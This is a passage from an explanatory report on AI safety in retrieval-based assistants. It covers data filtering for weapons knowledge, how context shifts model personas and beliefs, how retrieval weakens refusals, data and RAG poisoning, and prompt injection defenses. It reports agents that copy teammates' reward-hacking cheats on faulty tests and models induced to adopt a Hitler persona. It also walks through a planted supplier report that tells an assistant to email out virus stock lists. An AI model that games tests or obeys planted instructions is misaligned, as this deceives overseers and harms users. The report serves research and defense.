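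### The dispute over Anthropic's experience

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against relying on filtering training data to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. He granted that ignorance would protect against jailbreaks and stolen weights. But removing only text directly about such weapons had made a relatively small difference. Broader filters gave mixed results, and he thought one broad enough to work would remove so much chemistry and biology that the model would be much less useful to scientists.

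Wei expected the problem to get worse as models did more of their own research with tools and relied less on memory. He wrote that Anthropic had also tried to filter "this kind of data", "but it wasn't enough assurance against misuse". He didn't explain what that data was. The company preferred classifiers, which it could update quickly when a new jailbreak appeared. Wei limited his conclusion to these weapons and thought filtering might still make sense for other material, such as papers on how developers keep AI systems under control.

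Some readers drew a stronger conclusion, that filtering is either insufficient or unnecessary. Even if a filter removed all the dangerous knowledge and nothing else, a model with a search tool could still find it, so the developer would have to either train the model not to do so or monitor what it reads and writes. These readers argued that safeguards good enough to control search would also be good enough to stop a model from reciting what it had memorized.

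That would follow if the other safeguards were close to perfect. A monitor that sometimes fails is more likely to catch an attacker who has to get more past it. One well-disguised question may be enough to get a hazardous answer from an unfiltered model, but with a filtered model, someone first has to bring the hazardous text into the context, where the monitor can read it. In the discussion of the GRAM post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, a defender of filtering similarly argued that if a model derives dangerous instructions from a large body of virology in its context, the developer of a hosted model can flag that material before the model answers.

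The argument also assumes that somebody is monitoring requests, but nobody screens the requests people make to a downloaded model. O'Brien made this point in reply to Wei. He argued that developers of closed models can weigh filtering against classifiers, but those who publish their weights have few ways other than filtering to keep hazardous knowledge from an attacker.

O'Brien also thought Wei's post gave too little evidence. Wei didn't say how much the filters had reduced knowledge of ordinary biology, or whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. Such replacements had prevented most of the damage in O'Brien's own experiments. Readers couldn't tell whether the tests were textbook questions or long tasks designed by experts, or whether Anthropic had run the experiments at full scale. Others pointed out that Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic,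 had published encouraging results the year before.

The two accounts may be compatible. Chen's filter removed a third of a small model's advantage over guessing, which is progress for research but possibly far too little for a product. One participant suggested that Anthropic had needed to bring a much more capable model, with its tools, below the level at which the company's policy requires extra protection. A filter could reduce the risk substantially without getting the model below that level. But Anthropic hasn't published the measurements, so Wei's remark is better evidence of what one company decided than of how well filtering works.

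By the fall of 2026, O'Brien had become more worried about open models. He wrote that *Deep Ignorance* might have presented too optimistic a picture, since an attacker can fine-tune a filtered model or supply the missing text. He wanted developers to look for ways to stop an open model from learning hazardous knowledge and from reasoning about it in context. Such a model would be safer to publish, but a licensed laboratory could not use it with a store of hazardous knowledge.

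### Filtered models with search tools

Researchers could settle much of this by giving matched filtered and unfiltered models the same search tool and the same long task, then measuring how much each one helped people progress. The closest public test is older and was designed for a different question. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model, as dangerous as they could before the company decided whether to release it. For biology, they trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web.

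The resulting model did worse on biological risk tests than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below the "High" level of its risk scale. It may have been slightly more capable than other open models. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, but Wallace and colleagues had no unfiltered version to compare, so they couldn't tell whether the filter lowered its scores. gpt-oss may have done worse than o3 simply because it was a weaker model. More capable open models have appeared since.

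Kimi K3.1 Pro may soon provide a better test. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, said in October 2026 that it had reduced the model's hacking abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company planned to publish the model's weights. Once it does, outside researchers can connect the model to a search engine and a collection of security manuals and see how much of the lost ability comes back.

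### What a model learns from everything else

Search matters less if the model can work out the answer unaided. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how much of a skill a model picks up from material that doesn't teach it directly. They trained small transformers on chess games but excluded every reply to check (an attack on the king that the player must counter immediately) from the training loss.

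The clearest results come from a model with 64 million weights. When a player in check had at least two legal replies, the legal reply the model rated most likely was the move actually played 64 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a fully trained model and 30 percent for guessing. But the model put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check, while the fully trained model put 2 percent there. It had learned from the rest of the games what a good move looks like, but had only partly learned that check limits which moves are legal.

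The model could still read those replies, since the researchers had only stopped it from training to predict them. In a stricter version, they trained models only on games in which nobody gave check. These models ranked the played move first among the legal replies in 65 to 68 percent of test games, barely below fully trained models.

The result was very different on a second task, which used a chemical notation that writes a molecule as a line of text and repeats a digit to show where a ring of atoms closes. A model that had not trained to predict the closing digits gave the correct one a probability of 0.0004, so practice with the rest of the notation had not taught it this convention. But two training steps after the researchers restored the digits, the probability was 0.36.

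For chess, Marosi and Antal found a simple rule for what happens when a filter misses some of the material. Let *f* be the share of a skill's examples that remains in training. Then for a given position, and for models of equal general ability,

odds with share *f* = *f* × odds with all examples + (1 − *f*) × odds with none

Suppose a fully trained model favors legal replies by odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent, and a model trained on no examples gives them even odds. If a tenth of the examples slip through the filter, the odds are 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, or about 64 percent. Much of the skill in this example comes from the rest of the games, and the filter can't remove that part. The rule also worked well for the capitals of countries in a model with 7 billion weights, but its predictions were far off in several other domains until the researchers fitted it to each one.

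As models improved, those trained without the examples fell further behind fully trained ones, yet needed less data to catch up. Late versions of the chess models reached the target skill with under 1 percent of the data a new model would need, or up to 7.5 percent if a warm-up period on other text is included. Rathi and Radford found the same two trends in medicine as their models got larger.

Biology seems to fall between the chess moves and the ring digits. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well their smallest and largest protein models predicted the effects of mutations on viral proteins. The models trained without viral proteins improved with size about 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones, so they evidently learned something about viruses from other proteins. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 13 to 60 percent.

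### Reinventing what was removed

Picking up a skill during training is different from deriving a missing idea when it is needed. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested the second ability. The researchers, a different team from the one behind the limited memory models, used unlearning to suppress 20 famous algorithms one at a time, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They then gave the model a programming problem that it could solve fast enough only with the suppressed algorithm or an equally efficient one. The model could run code and submit solutions, and when one failed, a second copy of the model commented on what had gone wrong.

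The researchers ran 128 attempts for each algorithm at three levels of help. The first gave only the problem. The second added a hint about the general approach, and the third explained the method step by step in plain language. The table shows the average share of successful attempts.

| Model | No hint (%) | General hint (%) | Step-by-step hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
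| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

There were nine algorithms that none of the three models ever recovered without hints. The models recovered simple ideas easily. In 88 percent of attempts, for example, Gemma found a way to do what Dijkstra's algorithm does. But neither Gemma nor the Qwen models rediscovered Strassen's method of multiplying matrices, which depends on a non-obvious rearrangement of the arithmetic. When the steps were in its context, Gemma succeeded with Strassen's method 88 percent of the time.

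These results support restricting access to detailed procedures even when the general idea is public. A general hint raised success by only five to nine points, while the full steps raised it by around 40. The permission check on a retrievable store therefore matters most for the document that contains the steps.

The no-hint scores may overstate how well these models can invent, because unlearning leaves traces. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that facts a model no longer states directly can still come out in answers to questions that need several steps of reasoning. On the other hand, the models had at most 12 billion weights, far fewer than the strongest current models have. Zhao's team also chose a subject where a model can test each idea in seconds by running a program.

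Few hazardous details in biology allow that. Whether a procedure works can depend on a temperature, a strain or a piece of equipment, and researchers found the right ones through trial and error. A model may be able to narrow the options or suggest which experiment to run, but somebody still has to run it. One critic in the dispute over Wei's remark observed that a sufficiently capable model could work out every existing dangerous technology again, since people did it once. That's true in principle, but those people had laboratories, and many of them took years.

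### Discoveries that no filter could remove

A model needs no laboratory for mathematics or programming, and AI has already done more in these fields than rediscover known results. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems in which a language model proposes programs and other software tests them, have found new algorithms. Zhao and colleagues note that these outperform the best human-designed ones on selected tasks. Nobody could have filtered the new algorithms out of the training data, because they didn't exist yet.

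The same ability could become a security problem. Suppose a model found a new weakness in a widely used encryption method. Removing every published attack on that method from the training data would not have prevented the discovery. To prevent it, the developer would probably have had to remove much of the underlying mathematics, including knowledge with harmless uses.

A developer can still treat such a finding like any other document, keeping it out of the next model's training data and putting it in a store that only a few specialists may open. How long this helps depends on how soon another model finds the same thing. The biology assistant's developer can expect a longer delay for details that only an experiment can settle, unless someone has already posted them where a search engine can find them.

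## Can material in the context change a model's values or conduct?

Reading a restricted document affects the laboratory's assistant like a temporary change to its weights, and may change its conduct. In experiments, a few harmless facts have made a model answer as a dictator, and one teammate's dishonest solution has led normally honest AI agents to cheat. Neither the facts nor the solution contained planted instructions. Such changes normally end with the conversation, so they affect conduct but not lasting values, unless a developer later trains on what the model wrote.

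### A persona from ten facts

Fine-tuning on narrow material, such as insecure code, can change a model's whole character. Early attempts to get the same effect by putting the examples in the context failed. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, succeeded with a different kind of material. They gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers about details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace, daily habits and taste in music. No single answer identified him. They then asked the model who it was. In separate conversations, they asked it five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and another model scored its answers to these five for alignment from 0 to 100.

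Llama identified itself as Hitler half the time with about six facts in the context, and almost always with 15. Its alignment score fell from about 92 with no facts to about 53 with ten facts, and to between 20 and 30 with 32 facts. GPT-4.1 adopted the persona nearly as often, but its score stayed between 70 and 80. On a wider set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell only from about 91 to 74, because the persona barely changed many of the answers.

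Berczi and colleagues explain the sudden change as evidence adding up:

log odds of the persona = starting value + shift from fine-tuning + shift from the context

Suppose the log odds start at −6 and each fact adds 1. With three facts the log odds are −3, a probability of about 5 percent. With six they are 0, or 50 percent, and with ten they are 4, or 98 percent. The measured curve had roughly this shape.

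The method had almost no effect with up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names, although fine-tuning on such examples can change a model's persona. Berczi and colleagues think a context can evoke only characters that appeared often in the pretraining text. Ordinary virology papers are therefore unlikely to change a model's persona, but stories about hostile machines might. After a single example drawn from the killer robot in the 1984 film *The Terminator*, GPT-4.1 gave evil answers 44 percent of the time.

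The facts about Hitler were also written as first-person answers, so the model may have continued a role it was already playing. A retrieved biography would not put the assistant in that role. In the researchers' early findings, the model could only sometimes identify that it was imitating someone.

### What a model says and what it does

A long document can also shift a model's opinions without giving it a character to play. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them something to read or discuss, and asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which each action implied a view. A model might answer in favor of veganism, for example, and then choose a steakhouse when booking dinner.

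Pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and requests that one model would accept and the other would refuse. In the other conditions, a model either read up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive writers or researched them online, then answered 51 political questions. The table shows the percentage of stated views and actions that changed.

| Model | Debate: views | Debate: actions | Reading: views | Reading: actions | Research: views | Research: actions |
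|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |

Models' stated views and actions often changed by different amounts. After doing research, Gemini changed fewer than a tenth of its stated views but nearly a quarter of its actions. A developer who checked for drift by asking the model's opinion would have missed most of this change. When one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds, the other model's stated views changed early, while its actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

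Some of these changes may be harmless. A model should change its mind when it is given a good argument, and in some debates the more cautious model persuaded the other that a request was dangerous. Some of the changed actions may also be random variation between attempts at the same task. But random variation wouldn't explain why the models' stated views consistently moved toward the politics of the text they had read.

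Hiding the most relevant sentences did not reliably prevent the drift. After reading conservative texts, Grok changed 90 percent of its answers on a small set of questions, and it still changed 83 percent when the 50 most relevant sentences were hidden. Geng and colleagues conclude that the general framing of a long text matters more than particular statements in it. If so, hiding individual fields in a store can protect secret information without removing a document's slant.

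### Harmless documents and weaker refusals

Retrieval can make a model less safe, even when it replaces the model's own guesses with trusted documents. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found this for most of the 11 models they tested. They asked 5,592 harmful questions, first alone and then with five Wikipedia paragraphs that a search engine picked for each question. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 0.3 percent of the time without the paragraphs and 9.2 percent with them.

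About 95 percent of the sets of paragraphs contained no harmful answer, and Llama's rate with those sets was still 7.9 percent. GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6 to 11.4 percent with harmless paragraphs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent.

Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, for example by turning an account of how police track vehicles by GPS into advice on escaping pursuit. At other times it added dangerous knowledge from its weights, although its instructions were to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarize sources does not look enough like the requests used to train models to refuse.

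Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* when models could search for themselves. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o mini refused 96 percent of the time without search and 85 percent with Wikipedia. A small Qwen model's refusal rate fell from 96 to 68 percent with Wikipedia, and to 55 percent with one of two web search tools. Most of the drop in refusals came with the first document, and more accurate search made little difference. Telling the agents to consider safety before searching and answering reversed only part of the drop. On harmless requests, the one model they checked did no worse with search than without.

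Yu and colleagues concluded that the mere presence of retrieved text weakens a model's safeguards. But their agents also had instructions to search and summarize, which could have had the same effect. Later experiments that varied the documents suggest that the subject of the text matters.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models on harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, random harmless documents, documents on the subject that lacked the answer, and documents that contained the answer. All five models gave the most harmful responses when the documents contained the answer and the fewest when the documents were random. Documents on the subject that lacked the answer clearly increased harm in only one model, Qwen 2.5 7B. In one case, Qwen's response stated that the documents lacked the information and then gave a method that wasn't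 in them.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found a more general effect in eight open models that fetched web pages. They rated each response from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full help with a harmful request:

| What the model fetched | Average harm rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 |
| A page on an unrelated subject | 1.72 |
| A relevant page that argued against the harmful act | 2.25 |
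| A relevant page that helped with it | 2.91 |

Even a warning could make a model more compliant. One Qwen model refused to write a bomb threat until it read a page about evacuating a building, and then wrote a detailed one. The harmful details in such answers often weren't on the page, so they must have come from the weights. Hiding the topic-specific words made the models refuse again, even though the page's disapproving tone remained.

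The average rating for relevant pages fell from 2.66 to 2.44 when the model fetched the page before receiving the harmful request. Nawal and colleagues think a model is less likely to refuse a request it has already begun acting on. A laboratory's software could remove some of the effect, but not all of it, by retrieving passages in a separate step.

These results give a developer another reason to filter hazardous knowledge out of the weights. If a relevant page does harm by prompting the model to recall dangerous details, a model that never learned them has less to recall. This is only a prediction, because none of the four studies tested a filtered model. The restricted part of the store, however, resembles the worst condition in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, where the documents contain the answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered 41 percent of the harmful questions correctly in that condition, compared with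 6 percent without documents. The developer can't count on the assistant's refusals to protect a document it has already retrieved, so the permission check has to work before retrieval.

It's unclear how much of this weakness remains in current models, because none of the four studies included a leading model from 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models, because their questions would have violated the companies' terms of service. Pages that argued against the harmful act raised Nawal's rating by less than a tenth of a point on GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model, but by 0.39 and 0.61 on two Gemini models. The results on closed models suggest that better safety training can make the effect small.

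### One accepted cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a different kind of misconduct in 2026 models: cheating on programming problems. AI agents received problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor code to the tests and told them to report a task they could not complete. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

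Most of the 17 experiments used an OpenAI model called gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code that showed whether the system had accepted each entry. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

The record and the team instructions both influenced the agents. The instructions included a sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone but received this sentence, 30 cheated without seeing anyone else do it. When Vaid removed the sentence from the team instructions and left the record empty, 4 of 68 cheated.

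Agents seem to have taken acceptance of a cheat as permission to copy it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share who copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. But the agents could also see from the record that the cheat worked on a problem where every honest solution failed, which would explain why a rejected cheat still influenced them. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents who then read them still cheated.

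The effect varied greatly between models. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17 to 58 percent in gpt-5.6-terra and from 9 to 86 percent in the older gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. Values set in training can evidently withstand a bad example in the context. This may depend on the situation, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

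Vaid also tested whether cheating carried over to new problems. After finishing the first problem, agents received a second one with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Keeping only the notes thus cut the gap from 38 percentage points to 7, which suggests that the cheating carried over mostly through the transcript.

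In networks of 256 agents, where cheats were not labeled as accepted, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When agents could see an unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated, compared with 12 after a warning from one honest agent and 2 after warnings from two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent still cheated after a warning.

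A store that automatically adds agents' work can spread misconduct in the same way. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that shared a library of mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could make an unproved conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in a theorem. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library, so agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

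Outside an experiment, it's harder to tell how much one agent influences another. Exploits also spread among OpenAI agents through a message board in 2026, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

If the laboratory wants its assistant to save useful answers to the store, the software shouldn't mark an answer as approved just because it passed an automatic check. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests the agents can't see.

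### Compared with training on similar material

Berczi and colleagues come closest to directly comparing context with training, because they also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 of the facts about Hitler. For this persona, context had almost as much effect as training. The model identified itself as Hitler 99 percent of the time after five passes through the facts in fine-tuning, compared with about 90 percent with similar facts in its context.

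Broader misalignment has no common scale. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 27.7 percent of answers were broadly misaligned after fine-tuning, whereas Berczi's figures are average scores. The paper does suggest why training and reading context can produce the same result. It identifies a pattern of internal activity, present before any fine-tuning, that carries the misaligned persona. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning reduced misalignment to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4 percent. If the persona is already there, a suitable context might activate it too.

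A wider range of material seems to work in training than in context, as the bird names show. But the clearest differences are how long the change lasts and how easily a developer can undo it. A document's effect should end when the software removes both the document and anything the model wrote under its influence. Geng and colleagues measured opinions only right after the reading or debate, so it isn't known whether the drift fades if the conversation changes topic.

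Counterexamples in the context can partly undo fine-tuning. Berczi's team gave the fine-tuned model examples of an AI assistant's ordinary answers, such as that it has no body and so doesn't wear glasses. After two passes of fine-tuning, these examples recovered 68 percent of the lost alignment, but after five passes they recovered only 14 percent. *Conditional misalignment* describes models for which such repairs seemed complete, because they behaved well on standard tests, but which misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad training data.

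Text in the context can also make a model misbehave only in certain circumstances. Berczi and colleagues put markers around the facts about Hitler and mixed them with unmarked answers from an ordinary assistant. Llama then answered as Hitler when a question had the markers and mostly as an assistant when it did not. Starting a new conversation is therefore more reliable than asking a few test questions after the model reads a document, since those questions could miss such a change.

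### How context gets into the weights

A new conversation stops helping once the developer trains on the old one. Developers increasingly teach models to search by reinforcement learning. The model works through a question, calling a search engine as it goes, and the training algorithm rewards it if the final answer is right. The resulting transcript mixes the model's own words with retrieved passages. Leaving out the limits that such methods place on the size of each step, the training minimizes

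L = −Σₜ Iₜ · A · log p(yₜ | all earlier text)

Here yₜ is a token in the transcript, and A is positive if the attempt went better than expected and negative if it went worse. The multiplier Iₜ applies loss masking again, since it is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for a retrieved one.

Developers adopted this mask to improve performance. *Search-R1* (2025) found that it made training more stable and the model more accurate. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a small Llama model averaged 36.1 percent on seven sets of questions with the mask and 34.5 percent without it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, treats masking as a basic rule, because without it a model learns to predict the search engine's output as if the model had chosen that text itself. The guide also warns that the rule is easy to get wrong in code.

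The mask covers only the passage itself. If the assistant retrieves a protocol and then writes, "The cabinet must stay closed for thirty minutes," that sentence counts toward the loss because the model wrote it. *R-Search* (2025) deliberately trains on such extracts to teach the model to select and use evidence. The protocol is still in the context, so the model can predict "thirty" by copying it, as the limited memory models do with a date they have just looked up. Storing the number in the weights would therefore do little to reduce the loss, though none of these papers tests whether some of this information ends up there anyway.

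Masking keeps facts out of the weights more easily than it keeps out conduct. Suppose one of Vaid's agents reads a teammate's cheat during training, writes its own version and passes the test. The mask covers the teammate's code, but the agent's own cheat earns a reward, so training adjusts the weights to make that cheat more likely. Anthropic has found that reward hacking learned this way can develop into broader misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, reports some of the same effect outside a company's production training. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports that training models to search damaged their earlier alignment, even though the training masked the retrieved text.

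A habit learned in one setting may also spread to others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 versions of two small models, each under one fixed prompt, and tested them under other prompts. The new behavior tended to spread more widely when the model's internal activity under the training prompt was closer to its activity with no special prompt. By this account, a habit the biology assistant learned in its ordinary role would spread further than one it learned while playing an unusual character.

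The researchers also contained the spread by penalizing changes to the model's usual persona during training. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55 percent to at most 0.2 percent under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

Prompt distillation moves material from the context into the weights more directly. A model first answers questions with a long prompt in its context. The developer then deletes the prompt and trains the model to give the same answers without it. This saves computation when the prompt is a set of standing instructions. If the prompt includes retrieved documents, training has to put whatever they contributed to the answers into the weights, because the model can no longer copy it from the context. Masking the documents does not prevent this, because they have already been removed and the model wrote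 all the remaining tokens.

Continual learning would make the problem permanent. In its simplest form, the developer regularly fine-tunes a model on selected transcripts of its work, so that it learns how an organization does things. Some experimental designs update a small memory network inside the model while it reads, changing it most when the text is surprising. A false or bizarre document might then change the model more than an accurate one. The next user would also no longer be guaranteed the same model, unless the developer kept a separate memory for each user or group.

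### What to leave out of training

To stop all these routes, a developer would have to exclude much more from the training data than the retrieved passages. Quotations, summaries and notes based on a restricted document would have to keep the document's restrictions in the training data, as summaries in the store do. Even if the developer masked that text, the training data would still include decisions that the document had influenced. The developer can't find those decisions by matching text, because a model may act on a passage without repeating any of it.

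Dropping the whole transcript would be safer for restricted or untrusted material. The gate's log already records which entries the software returned for each request, so the developer can find the conversations that used them. The same check would have to cover prompts used for distillation and anything that writes to a model's long-term memory. It would miss documents that a user pasted in, so the software would need to label those separately.

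The assistant could still learn to search by practicing on open textbooks and ordinary papers, which would do little harm if some of their content ended up in the weights. But it would not learn from its work with the restricted protocols, so if it misread one, the laboratory would have to supply a correction, through the store or the instructions, each time it used the assistant.

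## Can a model read untrusted documents safely?

Nobody planted the encyclopedia articles that weakened models' refusals, but anyone who knows that an assistant searches the web, or a store that outsiders contribute to, can plant a document for it to find. The document might contain a false claim for the assistant to repeat or act on. It might also contain an instruction that the attacker hopes the assistant will follow as if it came from the user, which security researchers call prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden request for the last month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people, and if the attack works, an agent that was only supposed to summarize the inbox forwards the messages.

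A permission check doesn't prevent this. It controls who may read an entry, not whether the entry is true or safe.

### Poisoning the weights or the store

Keeping untrusted text in a retrievable store instead of training a model on it changes what an attacker has to do. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many planted documents it takes to give a model a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, scattering 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the training data of each. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

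The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

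When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of planted examples also mattered far more than their share of the training data. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 gave little protection. But these backdoors produce only narrow responses to a trigger, and the researchers didn't test whether one planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training. The result also doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model believe something false. Slocum's team used 40,000 documents to implant a single claim that the model would defend.

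Poisoning a retrieval store takes fewer documents than poisoning a model's training data. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports that an attack succeeded 90 percent of the time after the researchers added five texts for each targeted question to a database of millions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that needed only one text per question. These attacks may work less often on current models. Each planted text also targeted only one question and can affect only assistants that search that store, whereas a backdoor in the weights reaches every user of the model.

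Both kinds of poisoning are hard to notice. A model with a backdoor passes any test that doesn't include the trigger, and a poisoned store leads to a fluent wrong answer. *PoisonedRAG* found several defenses insufficient. *RevPRAG* (2024) instead looks for signs of poisoning in the model's internal activity.

Once somebody notices a wrong answer, its source is much easier to trace in the store than in the weights. The developer can use the gate's log to see which entries the software returned, read them, find out who added them and check whatever else came from the same source. To trace a backdoor in the weights, the developer would have to find a few hundred training documents among hundreds of millions, probably without knowing the trigger.

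Repair is also easier with retrieval, because the developer can delete a bad entry from the store, along with any copies or paraphrases, and the next search won't return it. In Souly's experiments, further training on clean text weakened the backdoors in the model's weights, but slowly, and at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the planted examples. The alternative is to remove the documents and train the model again.

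Filtering the training data could stop the attack earlier. If a filter caught 98 percent of planted documents, an attacker would have to plant 12,500 to get 250 through. O'Brien's keyword list did that well on biology, but planted documents don't need to share a vocabulary. A developer could exclude sources that strangers can edit, but would lose a lot of useful text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia.

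### A report with a lie and a command

Suppose a scientist at the vaccine laboratory asks her assistant to find out how long a new disinfectant takes to kill the virus she works with, add the time to the cleaning schedule, and email the schedule to her staff. The search returns a supplier's report that gives the time as one minute, when the correct figure is ten. The report also contains an instruction for any assistant that reads it to send the laboratory's list of virus stocks to an outside address.

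An ordinary assistant would handle the report like this:

1. The software copies the report into the context, after the developer's instructions and the scientist's request.
2. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens. Attention can draw on the supplier's words in the same way as on the scientist's, and only tendencies learned in training make the model treat the report as information rather than as orders.
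3. If those tendencies hold, the model ignores the command. If they fail, it opens the stock list and emails it to the attacker.
4. In both cases it probably writes "one minute" in the schedule, unless it remembers or reads something that casts doubt on the figure.

The theft is possible because the assistant can read private data, read untrusted text and send messages to outsiders. Simon Willison, a software developer who collects such attacks on his weblog, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The laboratory could prevent the theft by removing any one of the three. For example, it could block outside email for the rest of a task once the assistant has opened a supplier's report, although that wouldn't correct the cleaning schedule.

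### Ranking instructions and marking sources

The most direct defense is to train the model to rank its sources of instruction, so that it puts the developer's instructions above the user's and doesn't follow instructions found in retrieved documents. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the first training method of this kind appeared in 2024 and used made-up conflicts to teach GPT-3.5 three levels of priority. The 2026 paper uses five levels and weights violations by seriousness, so letting a search result override the platform's safety rules counts as worse than a mistake between neighboring levels.

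OpenAI now trains its models against an automated attacker that keeps producing new prompt injections, while also training them to finish the legitimate task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model followed higher-priority instructions 99.99 percent of the time when users tried to override them.

Other models do much worse. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that even leading models often violate the instruction ranking. Their fix, which needs no training, finds the parts of the attention step where lower-ranked text dominates. It then scales up the value vectors of the higher-ranked text and scales down those of the conflicting text. In models with 7 to 70 billion weights, this raised compliance with the higher-ranked instruction from under 18 percent to as much as 92 percent and barely slowed the models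 down.

A model can follow a ranking only if it can tell where each passage came from. Some systems therefore mark untrusted text before the model reads it, which is called spotlighting. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) also puts a numbered tag around each instruction. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the lower number, or the later one if the numbers are the same. A tag can enclose any stretch of text, so one message can contain passages with different privileges. The laboratory's store already labels each entry with its author and level of restriction, so its software could produce these tags.

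Training and tags make a model less likely to obey a planted command, but it may still obey one. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that if the separation between instructions and data is only probabilistic, an attacker can run an automated search for cases where it fails. Ranking instructions doesn't help against the supplier's false figure, since "one minute" isn't an instruction and doesn't conflict with one. Marking can help a little if the mark is kept in the answer, because a schedule that reads "one minute, according to the supplier" gives the staff a reason to check.

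### Keeping the reader away from the tools

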